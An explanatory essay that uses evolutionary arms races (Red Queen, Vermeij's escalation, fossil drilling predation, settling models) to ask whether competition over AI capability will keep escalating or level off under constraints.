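# Do AI capability competitions escalate without limit or settle at constraints? Evidence from evolutionary arms races

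## What an arms race is and the ways it can end

An arms race is a competition in which each side's improvement gives the other a reason to improve. Biologists use the term for predators and prey, parasites and their hosts, and rivals within one species. Many people now use it for the companies and states that develop artificial intelligence. It is an open question whether the rivals in such a competition will keep outdoing each other for as long as they exist, reach a point where further gains bring more drawbacks than benefits, or stop for some other reason.

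Forest trees are a familiar example of an arms race. A trunk takes a great deal of wood to build and gathers almost no light, and its main use is to lift a tree's leaves above its neighbours' leaves. The biologist Richard Dawkins pointed out in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009) that if all the trees in a forest could keep to a height of, say, ten feet, every one of them would save wood. Instead, as *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen 1993) describes, the trees grow taller and taller, using many more resources to gather on average the same sunlight as before. Something must limit this growth, because no forest is a kilometre high.

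In AI the contested trait is capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks it with an index that merges many benchmark tests into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The record was 136.6 in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer). It reached 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Over those 21 months the record rose by about 14 points a year, and the lead changed hands five times among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It changed again later in 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that by November newer models from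 the same two companies topped the index. People in the field call these systems and the companies that build them the frontier. The question for AI is whether the frontier will keep moving at this pace or stop somewhere, as the trees do.

### The definition and its two distinctions

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) gave biology its usual definition of an arms race. An adaptation in one lineage, such as better eyesight in a predator, changes the selection pressure on its prey, meaning which of them leave the most offspring. The prey then evolve a counter-adaptation, such as camouflage. If the camouflage in turn changes the selection pressure on the predator, a "runaway escalation" may follow. Escalation means a sustained rise in the level of the contested trait. Biologists call this two-way influence coevolution. The definition depends on it, so a prey species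 that becomes faster only because the climate has changed is not in an arms race. The definition does not require the escalation to last.

Dawkins and Krebs sorted arms races into four kinds using two independent distinctions. A race can run between species or within one. It can also be symmetric, where both sides compete at the same thing, or asymmetric, where the two sides want different things, as when one attacks and the other defends.

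| | Between species | Within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, against the birds that raise the chicks | Queen ants against worker ants, over how the colony divides its investment in offspring |
| Symmetric | Species that compete for the same resource | Males that compete with each other for mates |

Dawkins and Krebs (1979) expected symmetric races between species to matter little, because competing species tend to diverge. If one takes the larger seeds and the other the smaller, for example, the pressure on both eases. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues reached the same view in their 2014 review, *Running with the Red Queen*. Dawkins and Krebs took symmetric races within a species more seriously. They suggested that competition among males may lie behind Cope's Rule, the tendency of body size to increase over a lineage's history,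 and may drive some lineages extinct.

Competition between AI companies is symmetric, since they build the same kind of system for many of the same customers. It doesn't fit exactly into the distinction between arms races within a species and those between species. Companies that find separate specialities would resemble species that diverge, while companies that all pursue one general capability would resemble males competing within a species. Computer security is asymmetric, since it pits attackers against defenders.

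In an asymmetric race, the two sides often have unequal stakes. A fox that loses a chase loses a meal, while a rabbit that loses it dies, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle and argued that the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. Brockhurst and colleagues note an exception for prey that can poison or injure a predator, because the predator may also die if it makes a mistake.

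### Level, effort and position

People who talk about "winning" or "accelerating" a race tend to mix up the level of the trait, the effort that goes into it, and the relative position of the rivals. For a tree, the level is its height, the effort is the energy it puts into its trunk, and the position is its share of the light.

Suppose two trees, A and B, divide 100 units of light in proportion to their heights, and each metre of trunk takes 2 units to build and maintain.

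| Stage | Height (A, B) | Cost (A, B) | Light (A, B) | Left over (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 m, 5 m | 10, 10 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| A grows | 10 m, 5 m | 20, 10 | 67, 33 | 47, 23 |
| B grows to match | 10 m, 10 m | 20, 20 | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

By the last row, the level and the effort have both doubled, but each tree still has half the light and has less left over for seeds than at the start. Yet each step increased what the tree taking it had left over at the time, from 40 units to 47 for A and from 23 to 30 for B.

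The level can also rise while effort stays the same. If stronger wood meant that trees needed only 1 unit per metre, each tree could reach 20 metres with the 20 units it now uses to reach 10. Similarly, AI capability can rise because companies spend more or because researchers find better methods, so a ceiling on spending would not by itself stop the gains from better methods.

The AI figures can be much firmer evidence of level than of position. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90 per cent confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, one of 159.0 to 164.9. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so it is uncertain which model was ahead. The rise of 26 points since September 2024 is far too large to result from this uncertainty. Position also depends on the choice of trait. When Lee split the index by subject, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with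 a record 170 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. A high benchmark score also does not guarantee usefulness at work. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. None of these scores measures effort, which would require figures for money, chips and researchers' time.

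### The Red Queen

The best-known account of rivals that improve without getting ahead comes from the American biologist Leigh Van Valen. In 1973 he argued from fossils that a species' chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has already existed. If half the species in a group disappear within five million years, half of the remainder disappear in the next five. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) explains that this is odd because, if evolution improves species, later ones should last longer than their ancestors. Van Valen's answer was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which also adapt, so each must keep adapting to hold its place. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.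 The hypothesis rested on an assumption about the resource budget, the total energy or money that competitors can draw on. In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, Van Valen took the energy available to a set of interacting organisms to be roughly constant, so that one species' gain is a loss to others. Oxfordstrat's profile *Leigh Van Valen* reprints his 1973 conclusion that "no species can ever win". Later fossil studies, including one on sharks and rays reported by Nautilus, have challenged the constant rate of extinction, but biologists still use the wider idea.

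### Two patterns and a test that separates them

The Red Queen hypothesis concerns species' positions relative to their rivals and doesn't specify whether their traits keep escalating. Species might hold their place by becoming ever faster or better armed, or by changing back and forth without improving overall. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues describe these possibilities as two models in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*. In arms race dynamics, both sides accumulate improvements, so later forms beat earlier rivals. In fluctuating selection, the favoured forms keep changing. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which then becomes rare, and when another type becomes common, the parasites adapt to that one.

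According to Brockhurst and colleagues, the course of an arms race depends on what decides each encounter. When the larger value wins, as when a weevil needs a snout longer than the fruit wall is thick, selection pushes both sides toward larger values. When a parasite must match its host, no parasite type is best against all hosts, and rare host types have the advantage. Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a chase, in which the victim evolves away from its exploiter in any of several directions and the exploiter follows, as with pine cones and the crossbills that feed on them.

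These patterns are hard to tell apart by observing only the present, because both sides keep evolving in each of them. A time-shift test can distinguish them. Researchers freeze samples of a host and its parasite at intervals, or recover dormant ones from pond mud. They then expose hosts from one date to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates, and count the infections. Under arms race dynamics, later parasites infect more hosts because they have accumulated more improvements. Under fluctuating selection, the parasites' success rises and falls with the gap in time between host and parasite.

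Gandon and colleagues compared results from two pairs of hosts and parasites. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, evolving together in the laboratory, fitted the arms race pattern. Other researchers had revived water fleas and a bacterial parasite from about 30 years of pond sediment. This pair did not fit the pattern, because the parasites infected hosts from their own time better than earlier or later hosts.

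The test can mislead when the gap in time is short. Gandon and colleagues show why with a model in which host and parasite types rise and fall in regular waves and the parasite's wave lags behind the host's. For samples taken at single moments, the parasite's average success is

W(D) = ½ + A·A′·cos(C − B·D)

where D is the time by which the parasite sample is later than the host sample, A and A′ are the sizes of the two waves, B sets their speed, and C is the lag. Take waves of size 0.3 and a lag of one eighth of a cycle. Parasites from an eighth of a cycle before the hosts then succeed 50 per cent of the time, parasites from the same date 56 per cent, and parasites from an eighth of a cycle later 59 per cent. So far this looks exactly like an arms race. Parasites from half a cycle later succeed only 44 per cent of the time. A steady rise over a short period is therefore weak evidence that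 later forms will go on beating earlier ones.

### The possible outcomes

Dawkins and Krebs listed four ways an arms race can end: one side drives the other extinct, one side reaches its optimum and prevents the other from reaching its own, both sides reach an optimum, or the race cycles without a stable end. To cover people as well as animals, the list must also include continued escalation and deliberate restraint.

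- Continued escalation. The level keeps rising because each further step still pays for the side that takes it.
- Settling. The level stops rising because further gains are not worth their cost, while the competition goes on. Dawkins and Krebs gave flowers and bees as a case where both sides may come to rest. In the two-tree example, growth stops paying at 12.5 metres each: one more metre would win a tree 1.9 units of light and cost it 2. The cost is the constraint, a word that covers anything that caps a trait or makes more of it too expensive. If the constraint loosens, the stopping point moves. At 1 unit per metre it would be 25 metres.
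- Cycling. The level rises, falls and rises again, or the favoured forms replace each other in turn. Brockhurst and colleagues expect such cycles where extreme traits carry heavy costs, so that escalation gives way to a retreat. Often the cost is a trade-off, a loss in one ability that comes with a gain in another.
- Escape by one side. One rival gets so far ahead, or changes in such a way, that the other can no longer respond effectively.
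- Extinction or exit. One side dies out, goes bankrupt or leaves for another contest, as a parasite does when it moves to a new host species. The remaining side may soon face a new opponent, so the end of one rivalry need not end the escalation.
- Agreed restraint. The rivals hold the level down by choice. Two trees that kept to 5 metres would have 40 units each to spare, against 25 each at the height where growth stops paying. But a tree that grew to 10 metres while its neighbour kept to the limit would have 47, which is why such agreements are hard to keep. Trees cannot make them at all, and Dawkins remarks that people find them difficult even with the gift of foresight.

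There are three positions on which outcome to expect. People who expect escalation think competition keeps raising the level of the trait over the long run. They think constraints slow or redirect the rise, and rivals eventually find new resources or methods.

People who expect an arms race to settle think each further gain takes more resources and brings less benefit, until the next one is no longer worth pursuing. The rivals then keep competing at a level set by energy, money, materials or physical limits.

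People who expect cycles and breakdowns think arms races seldom escalate forever or settle permanently. Races reverse, collapse or shift to a different trait, and they can start again when conditions change.

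## The case that competition keeps escalating

Geerat Vermeij, a palaeontologist at the University of California, Davis, makes the fullest biological argument for long-run escalation. In *Power, competition, and the nature of history* (2019), he argues that competition has driven life toward greater power throughout its history. He uses power in the physical sense, meaning the energy an organism takes up and uses in a given time. Van Valen had measured competition in energy alone, but Vermeij prefers power because competition takes time. If two animals find the same carcass, the one that eats faster gets more of it.

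### Vermeij's argument from power

Organisms compete because resources are scarce where they live, even when the world as a whole has plenty. Winners gain or use more power than their rivals, or lose less. Vermeij cites laboratory experiments by J. P. DeLong in which power predicted which of two species would win. Vermeij counts warm blood, fast growth, rapid movement, large bodies and life in organised groups among the typical traits of winners, and all of these take a lot of power.

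Many losing lineages survive. Some retreat to places with less energy and fewer threats, where they become slower and more specialised. Others stay and evolve stronger defences or weapons as their enemies become more powerful. Vermeij calls this escalation, a term he uses more broadly than usual to cover any adaptation to increasingly powerful enemies, even when no two species are driving each other's evolution. Escalation spreads power from a few winners to much of the ecosystem.

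Escalation could not continue for long if the supply of energy and nutrients stayed the same. Vermeij argues that active organisms enlarge this supply. Burrowing clams carry oxygen into the seabed and make it more productive, and grazing animals often stimulate the plants they eat. Animals and microbes also recycle nutrients that sediment would otherwise bury. The larger supply can then support organisms that use still more power. Power rises in steps because a lineage only occasionally evolves a trait that exploits the larger supply, such as warm blood or a more efficient leaf.

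Where a competition can end depends partly on whether the supply of resources grows, as in Vermeij's account, or stays roughly constant, as in Van Valen's. In the two-tree example, growth stopped bringing a net gain at 12.5 metres each because the trees were dividing a fixed 100 units of light. If the supply instead grew from that point with the square root of the trees' combined height, growth would stop bringing a net gain at about 28 metres each. If the supply grew in direct proportion to their combined height, every extra metre would bring a tree 4 units of light and use up 2, so growth would always bring a net gain. A growing supply can therefore postpone settling, but it prevents settling only if it keeps pace with the resources used in competing.

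Vermeij gives several kinds of evidence that power has risen. The volume of the largest organisms has increased by 18 orders of magnitude since early life, mostly in two jumps, when complex cells appeared and when animals did. Flowering plants, which began to spread about 100 million years ago, raised the maximum rate of photosynthesis on land at least fourfold. The thickest shell beds on the seabed measured about 65 centimetres in the Ordovician and Silurian periods, more than 400 million years ago, 2 metres in the Jurassic and 6 metres in recent times, which suggests that more shelled animals lived there. Estimates of the total growth of plants and algae also show a rise over time. Vermeij thinks the true rise was larger, because the estimates rely on carbon buried in sediments and miss the carbon that organisms recycled.

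This trend applies to the most powerful competitors, not necessarily to the average organism. Vermeij thinks most lineages have lost power since their peak because others overtook them. The largest land animals lived in the age of the dinosaurs, which seems to contradict the trend. Vermeij responds that social groups took over the role of giant individuals. He may be right, but the trend is harder to refute if the unit of measurement can change from the body to the group.

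A more general objection is that the maximum can rise without competition. Life began with small, low-powered organisms, and there was little room for anything smaller. If lineages then changed at random, some would become larger, and the maximum size would rise because variety had increased. Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon have developed a model of this kind. Vermeij replies that competition and natural selection operate everywhere in life, so a model without them could apply almost nowhere. But the presence of competition everywhere doesn't establish how much of this trend it caused. The rise in total productivity is better evidence for his view, because a few unusually large organisms would not produce it by themselves.

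Vermeij expects power to rise "as long as positive feedbacks prevail over negative ones", and he leaves open whether the present surge in human energy use will last or end in collapse. His argument therefore supports a very long rise, but not one that is certain to continue.

### Half a billion years of drill holes

If Vermeij is right, predators should have become more powerful over time. Some sea snails and other small predators bore through a shell to eat the animal inside, and each hole records one attack. Klompmaker, Kowalewski and colleagues used these holes to estimate the size of predators that left few other traces of their meals (*Increase in predator-prey size ratios throughout the Phanerozoic history of marine ecosystems*, 2017).

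The researchers first checked whether wider holes indicate larger predators. They compiled 556 measurements of modern drillers, each paired with the hole the driller had made. The drillers came from 14 families and included snails, roundworms and single-celled organisms. Larger drillers made wider holes, and one line on a logarithmic graph described the relationship well across all groups.

Klompmaker and colleagues then gathered data on 6,943 drilled fossil shells from two groups of prey, molluscs and brachiopods (which look like clams but aren't molluscs). The fossils range from the Ordovician, which began about 485 million years ago, to the Quaternary, which covers the last 2.6 million years. For each series of measurements, they tested which of three models fitted best: stasis, in which values vary around a fixed level; an unbiased random walk, in which each step is as likely to go down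 as up; or a directional trend, in which the steps tend to go one way.

| Measurement | Change from Ordovician to Quaternary | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the hole, which indicates predator size | Median rose from 0.35 to 3.25 mm | Unbiased random walk |
| Size of the drilled shell | No trend | Stasis |
| Size of the predator relative to its prey | Rose 67-fold | Directional trend |

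In modern drillers, a hole 0.35 millimetres wide corresponds to a predator with a shell about 5 millimetres long, and a hole 3.25 millimetres wide to one about 50 millimetres long. By this measure, predators became about ten times longer. The 67-fold figure is much higher because it compares the share of the prey's shell area that the hole takes up, and a hole nine times as wide has more than eighty times the area.

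An unbiased random walk fits the hole widths best, which weakens their growth as evidence of escalation. Someone who tosses a coin and steps forward for heads and back for tails will often finish a long way from the start, and predators might likewise have grown without a sustained push. The case for such a push therefore depends on the ratio, but part of the ratio's rise came from a change in diet. Drillers of a given size attacked smaller prey in the last 66 million years than in the Paleozoic, which ended 252 million years ago.

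Klompmaker and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in the ratio. The ranges of hole and prey sizes did not widen significantly, which counts against the idea that the ratio rose only because variety increased. The prey also changed over time, from mostly brachiopods in the older samples to mostly molluscs in the later ones. To test whether this explained the trend, they shuffled the hole sizes within each group of prey while keeping the groups in their periods. The shuffled data overwhelmingly fitted stasis, so the change in prey could not have produced the trend by itself. The trend also survived when they left out holes that parasites might have made.

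Over time, more of the prey lived buried in sediment or moved around, but they did not get larger. Klompmaker and colleagues consider these changes in behavior consistent with pressure from predators, since a buried or moving animal is harder to catch. A researcher who measured only the size of the prey would therefore find no escalation, even if the prey were responding in other ways.

They attribute the larger predators largely to the food supply. Molluscs contain more flesh than brachiopods of the same size, and prey of all kinds probably became more abundant. Predators also increasingly faced predators of their own. Temperature and oxygen levels did not track the size ratio. Vermeij's claim that a richer supply supports more powerful competitors fits these findings better than a simple race between drills and shells, in which thicker shells would have forced the drillers to improve.

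### An arms race in one Cambrian species

Data that cover hundreds of millions of years cannot easily show one species responding to another. Bicknell, Campione and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive responses in Cambrian predator and prey highlight the arms race*, looked for such a response in a single species, *Lapworthella fasciculata*. This small marine animal, distantly related to brachiopods, had hard, cone-shaped plates. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Study Reveals Oldest-Known Evolutionary “Arms Race”* (2025), the plates are 517 million years old, and the largest are slightly smaller than an apple seed. A predator, probably a soft-bodied mollusc or worm, made holes in more than 200 of them.

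The plates come from a series of rock layers in South Australia, so Bicknell and colleagues could compare older plates with younger ones. *Predator-Prey Arms Race Revealed In 517-Million-Year-Old Fossils Is World’s Oldest* (Luntz, 2025) reports that the layers are 14 metres thick altogether and that the share of plates with holes rose from 1 to 4 per cent while the plates became thicker. According to ScienceAlert's more detailed account, the plates thickened after a spell of attacks, and holes became less common. The share with holes then rose to a peak of almost 4 per cent, the plates thickened again, and the share fell to about 2 per cent.

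The holes stayed the same width throughout. Cosmos' *Evidence of a 517-million-year-old “arms race” in the ocean* explains that this suggests the predator became better at piercing plates without growing larger. Klompmaker and colleagues' method infers improvement from size, so it would have detected no change in such a predator.

*Exploring abnormal Cambrian-aged trilobites in the Smithsonian collection* had earlier proposed a similar test for trilobites, comparing one species at different levels of the same rock formation to see whether its defences change along with its injuries. The repeated rise and fall is also what we would expect if each side responded to the other. But the main statistical result is a positive correlation between plate thickness and the frequency of holes, which could have other causes. Thin plates with holes may have broken up more often than thick ones, leaving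 too few of them to count. A change in the seawater might also have made hard plates easier to build. The predator is unknown, so the only evidence that it improved is the damage it did.

If the arms-race interpretation is correct, predators and prey were already driving each other's evolution early in the history of animals. The evidence doesn't show how far this went, because no one knows how much time the 14 metres of rock represent, and the rise, fall and second rise in holes could be part of a long escalation or a cycle.

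Another Cambrian find illustrates Vermeij's wider sense of escalation, which doesn't require an identifiable opponent. *Evolutionary escalation in an exceptionally preserved Cambrian biota from the Grand Canyon* describes *Kraytdraco*, a marine worm whose teeth had finer branching structures than those of any other known member of its group, living or fossil. The paper presents them as part of a general rise in standards of performance across many kinds of animal. The fossils are good evidence of how complex the teeth became in one lineage, but much weaker evidence that competition was the cause.

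### The Mesozoic marine revolution

The most famous proposed case of escalation is the Mesozoic marine revolution. During the Mesozoic era (252 to 66 million years ago), and especially toward its end, predators that could crush or drill shells became more common and more varied. Many of their prey evolved stronger shells or moved into the sediment.

Drilling by predators did not become a common cause of death for seabed molluscs until the late Mesozoic, according to *Drilling predation on Early Jurassic bivalves* (2023). *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution* reports that the increase in drilling closely matched the molluscs' move into the sediment. Heavy drilling began in the Cretaceous, the last period of the Mesozoic, when more shells also had repair scars. These scars form when an animal survives an attack and mends its shell, so they are independent evidence that predators were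 attacking. Molluscs and their predators therefore changed at about the same time, as one would expect in an arms race.

An increase in attacks doesn't always start an arms race. Drilling of sea urchins intensified only in the Eocene, which began 56 million years ago, long after the molluscs had responded to their own predators. *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution* found no matching change in how urchins diversified. In some recent populations, more than 95 per cent of urchins have drill holes, but the average share stayed low for most of the period studied, so drilling may have killed too few urchins to select for much better defences.

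It is also unclear how long the revolution lasted. A review, *Post-Paleozoic patterns in marine predation* (2002), concluded that predation pressure generally increased from the Mesozoic onward, in episodes. For the Cenozoic, the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, the review found no clear trend toward more spines or tougher layers in shells, and no major increase in drilling or repair scars. It suggested that shell-crushing predators may have had a diffuse effect on their prey, because most of them eat many kinds. Armour may therefore have levelled off even while the ratio of predator size to prey size kept rising. An ecosystem can still be escalating in some traits after others have settled.

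### Whether predators drove the trend

Even if predators and defences both increased, one need not have caused the other. Madin, Alroy and colleagues (2006) tested for a connection in *Statistical independence of escalatory ecological trends in Phanerozoic marine invertebrates*, using worldwide data on fossil seabed animals from the last 540 million years. As the escalation hypothesis predicts, carnivores became relatively more common, and so did other animals that burrow or move around. But the associations between these trends were either statistically insignificant or could be explained by differences in how well the fossils had survived. They concluded that there was no evidence that escalation drives ecological trends across the world over millions of years.

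The test is demanding because any two things that both increase over 500 million years will correlate, even if they are unrelated. If predators cause prey to burrow, there should be a closer connection, such as a larger rise in burrowing when predators increase faster than usual.

Dietl and Vermeij (2006), in their *Comment on “Statistical independence of escalatory ecological trends in Phanerozoic marine invertebrates”*, objected that these were the wrong data. Global figures combine places with very different conditions, so they can hide what happens where particular predators and prey meet. They also argued that diversity counts are unsuitable for testing escalation. For example, a species can evolve a much stronger shell without splitting into more species, and a species count would miss the change.

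Madin, Alroy and colleagues (2006), in *Response to comments on “Statistical independence of escalatory ecological trends”*, replied that their critics had not disputed the results. They argued that if escalation can be seen only at fine scales, this diminishes the theory, and that the claim "needs to be tested, not asserted". They added that escalation also had no effect on how often the groups occurred as fossils, so the problem was not confined to counts of diversity.

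Later work on drilling gives some support to the concern about scale. *Scale dependence of drilling predation in the Holocene* points out that what happens between predators and prey in one place may not hold across a region, because their interactions vary in strength and animals move between places. The share of drilled shells in a community can also change merely because an easily drilled species becomes more common. These are good reasons to distrust a simple global average, but they are also a problem for Vermeij, whose argument about power is explicitly about ecosystems and the whole planet. If local arms races cancel out or disappear at larger scales, they cannot have caused power to rise at those scales. He can still reply that his trend is about the most powerful competitors, while Madin and colleagues measured how common whole groups were.

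A second global compilation found a strong connection between predation and diversity, instead of between predation and defences. Huntley and Kowalewski (2007), in *Strong coupling of predation intensity and diversity in the Phanerozoic fossil record*, collected figures on how often fossil species have drill holes and repair scars. Their database, described in *The fossil record of predation* (Kowalewski and Huntley, 2007), drew on 196 publications and covers 2,291 species occurrences over 550 million years. Traces of predation became notably more frequent by the Ordovician, earlier than several previous studies had suggested. After that, their frequency rose and fell with the number of kinds of marine animal, whichever corrections and methods the researchers used.

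Huntley and Kowalewski offered three explanations for the match between predation and diversity and did not choose between them. The two may be linked ecologically over the long term. Alternatively, having more species may make it more likely that some will evolve complex ways of hunting. Or the match may be an artefact, because researchers find both more rare species and more of the rarer kinds of damage in well-sampled periods. Only the first explanation would give much support to the view that interactions between predators and prey shape long-term evolution.

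The frequency of attacks also does not measure how capable predators or prey are. Drill holes could become twice as common because predators had become more numerous, with no change in how well they drilled or how well shells resisted them. Repair scars are even harder to interpret, since they record failed attacks and could increase because prey had become tougher. De Baets, Huntley and colleagues (2021), in *Phanerozoic parasitism and marine metazoan diversity*, found that the median share of animals with signs of parasites was 5 per cent in the Paleozoic, 4 per cent in the Mesozoic and 10 per cent in the Cenozoic. Parasite attacks evidently became more common in the Cenozoic, after no significant change between the first two eras, but this does not show that parasites had become better at infecting hosts.

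The fossil record is good evidence that the power of the leading competitors and the productivity of ecosystems rose over a long period. The evidence that rivals caused this rise by driving each other on is mixed. It is strongest for particular cases, such as Cretaceous molluscs and the predators that drilled into their shells, and weakest for the world as a whole.

### The escalation view of AI

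People who expect AI competition to keep escalating usually argue from business and national security rather than fossil evidence, but their reasoning resembles Vermeij's. They think that no rival can stop without falling behind, that success brings more resources for further competition, and that more capable AI makes the next advance easier.

A company that stopped improving its models could lose customers, investors and researchers to competitors only a few months ahead, and it would still have to pay for the computing capacity it had ordered. The top position on Epoch AI's index changes often, so the leader has little room to slow down and a company just behind has a realistic chance of overtaking it. Governments face a similar problem with higher stakes. A state that held back would have to trust its rivals to do the same, even though it might not know what they were training, and it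 could end up at a military disadvantage if they kept going. On this view, fear of powerful AI can also speed up its development, because people who think the technology is dangerous but expect someone to build it may prefer to build it themselves.

The second part of the argument is that the prize grows with capability, whereas the trees in a forest divide a fixed supply of sunlight. An AI system that can draft letters competes for part of an office's software budget, while one that can do all of an engineer's work competes for the engineer's salary. A system that could design medicines or run a company well would be worth even more. Revenue, and investment in the hope of future revenue, then pay for more chips, power stations and research, much as burrowing clams make the seabed richer.

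As with the trees, however, the prize must grow fast enough to cover the rising cost of each advance. The companies must also be able to keep enough of it. If several sell nearly identical systems, they may cut prices until most of the benefit goes to their customers. People who expect escalation answer that investors will accept losses for a long time if they think the eventual winner could take over a large part of the economy, and that governments will pay for security even without a profit.

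The most distinctive part of the argument is that AI can speed up AI research. Biology offers only a loose parallel. Vermeij argues that powerful organisms make natural selection more efficient, because they can move to places that suit their traits and so depend less on luck. But organisms don't design their offspring, whereas AI systems can help build their successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting new methods.

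This leads to acceleration only if AI speeds up research by more than the difficulty of research grows. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose each generation of AI takes 1.5 times as much research to build as the one before, but also makes research twice as fast. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third 6.75. If each generation makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the intervals are 12, 15 and 18.75 months, so capability still rises, but more and more slowly. The first case cannot continue forever, because it would require infinitely many generations within 48 months. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time, and factories can produce only so many chips.

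For this reason, few people who speak of AI escalating "without limit" mean it literally. Most mean that no constraint will stop AI before it is far more capable than people, and that rivals will find ways around the constraints they meet on the way. If chips are scarce, for example, companies have more reason to look for methods that use fewer of them. Vermeij's history of life offers a precedent for this view, because power kept rising despite repeated setbacks. But those setbacks were short only on a geological scale. By his estimate, the falls in power after mass extinctions and the recoveries from them took up at most 20 million of the last 540 million years, and a single one of these interruptions could have lasted longer than the human species has existed.

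## The case that competition settles where further gains cost too much

Vermeij's trend toward greater power takes hundreds of millions of years to appear. Over a million years or so, many species barely change, even while competing with their neighbours. People who expect arms races to settle argue that competition normally produces this stability because further gains would eventually do a species more harm than good.

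A snail that grows a thicker shell uses energy that could have gone to offspring, and a tree that grows a taller trunk makes fewer seeds. The first increases usually help enough to make up for this loss, but later ones tend to help less and take more energy. Eventually individuals that grow a still thicker shell or taller trunk leave fewer offspring than those that don't, and the trait stops increasing.

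A race that has settled can still use up a lot of resources, as it does for the trees. Course notes from the University of Helsinki describe a model in which larger animals win contests but need more upkeep or are less likely to survive. The population would grow fastest if every animal were as small as possible, but evolution can lead to larger ones.

### A peak that moves away and a peak within reach

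A species can stop at the best level of a trait only if it can reach that level. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) compares two models from the 1980s that differ on whether it can. The paper contains some of the best arguments that escalation usually stops, although Vermeij argues for escalation over the whole history of life.

Both models treat evolution as a climb toward a peak, the form that would serve a species best in its current environment. Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith (1984) used the remaining distance, called the lag load, to predict how fast a species evolves. A species far from its peak evolves quickly and slows down as it gets closer. But when other species improve, they move the peak. For example, a species might close half of its lag in each period, after which its rivals' improvements move the peak 10 units further away. Once the lag is 20 units,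 the species climbs 10 units in every period and the peak recedes by 10, so the climb never ends. Vermeij and Roopnarine describe the model's peak as an extreme that species always approach but never reach.

Michael Rosenzweig, Joel Brown and Thomas Vincent (1987) instead placed the peak at a compromise. For example, the fastest possible legs might be so light that they often broke, in which case the best legs would be somewhat slower and stronger. A species can reach such a peak. Selection then works against departures in either direction (stabilizing selection), and the species stays as it is until something outside changes the whole system. If the peak in the numerical example stopped moving, the lag would be 20, then 10, then 5, and soon almost nothing.

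The two models differ mainly in whether more of a trait is always better. In the 1987 model, traits with no upper bound kept escalating, while traits that had a bound, or that could not change independently of each other, settled. In a species with both kinds of trait, some escalated while others settled. No physical trait is unbounded, which favours the second model in the long run. But the bound may be far above the trait's current level, and the second model doesn't predict how much escalation comes first.

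### Three assumptions behind the Red Queen

Vermeij and Roopnarine reject three assumptions they find in Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis and recommend that biologists retire it as a general account of evolution.

The first assumption is that species adapt continuously. Vermeij and Roopnarine reply that most species are merely good enough, and stay so under a wide range of conditions. Mussels are rare below the tide line, where predators eat them, even though they grow faster and larger there than between the tides. Hermit crabs typically live in shells so small that they produce fewer young than they could. Animals also cope with new threats without genetic change, by learning or by growing defences only when an enemy is present. Trade-offs hold species back too, and ease only when a species has more energy available or a trait comes to require less of it. Vermeij and Roopnarine therefore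 expect short bursts of improvement, often after the climate warms or geological change releases nutrients, separated by long periods of stability.

The second assumption is that species often drive each other extinct. The clearest cases of such extinctions come from islands and lakes where people have introduced new species. On continents and in the open sea, the losers usually survive in places where their enemies are absent or ineffective. A species that falls behind can therefore often survive without catching up.

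The third assumption is that species divide a fixed supply of resources. Vermeij and Roopnarine cite chemical evidence that the seawater concentration of phosphate, a nutrient that limits the growth of marine life, rose almost sevenfold between the earlier and later parts of the last 540 million years. Rejecting this assumption supports the settling view less than rejecting the other two does, because a growing supply delays settling.

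### A game with three species

Vermeij and Roopnarine also tested the Red Queen with a simple game. Three species each have one trait, which can go up or down. Each species affects the other two, so there are six effects. An effect is positive if a rise in one species' trait causes a rise in the other's, and negative if it causes a fall, which gives 64 possible configurations. The game begins when the first species' trait rises by one unit. In each later step, every species responds to the directions in which the other two have just moved. If they push it in opposite directions, its trait stays the same.

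Vermeij and Roopnarine report that only three of the 64 configurations keep all three species changing in one direction. In eight others, the species that began the game eventually stops changing while the other two continue. In the rest, every trait oscillates or stops changing. Under their rules, the first count should be four, because configuration 23, which they list as oscillating, is the same as configuration 45 with two species' names exchanged. Even with four, only one configuration in sixteen fits the Red Queen hypothesis.

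The result depends heavily on giving every configuration equal weight. An arms race, in which all the effects are positive, is one of the four configurations that never stop. The count suggests that this arrangement would be unusual if nature assembled communities at random, but it doesn't show that an arms race stops once the arrangement exists. The result also depends on the number of species. With two species, the same rules keep both changing in one direction in two of the four configurations.

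Another weakness is that all the effects are equally strong. Two opposing pushes cancel out only if they are equally strong, so if one were twice as strong, the species would keep moving. This may not change the overall conclusion, because models with unequal strengths often settle as well. *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity leaves areas of niche space*, which simulates competitors with two traits, reports that most randomly chosen strengths of competition lead to a stable community. Others lead to endless cycles, and with more traits the changes can become chaotic.

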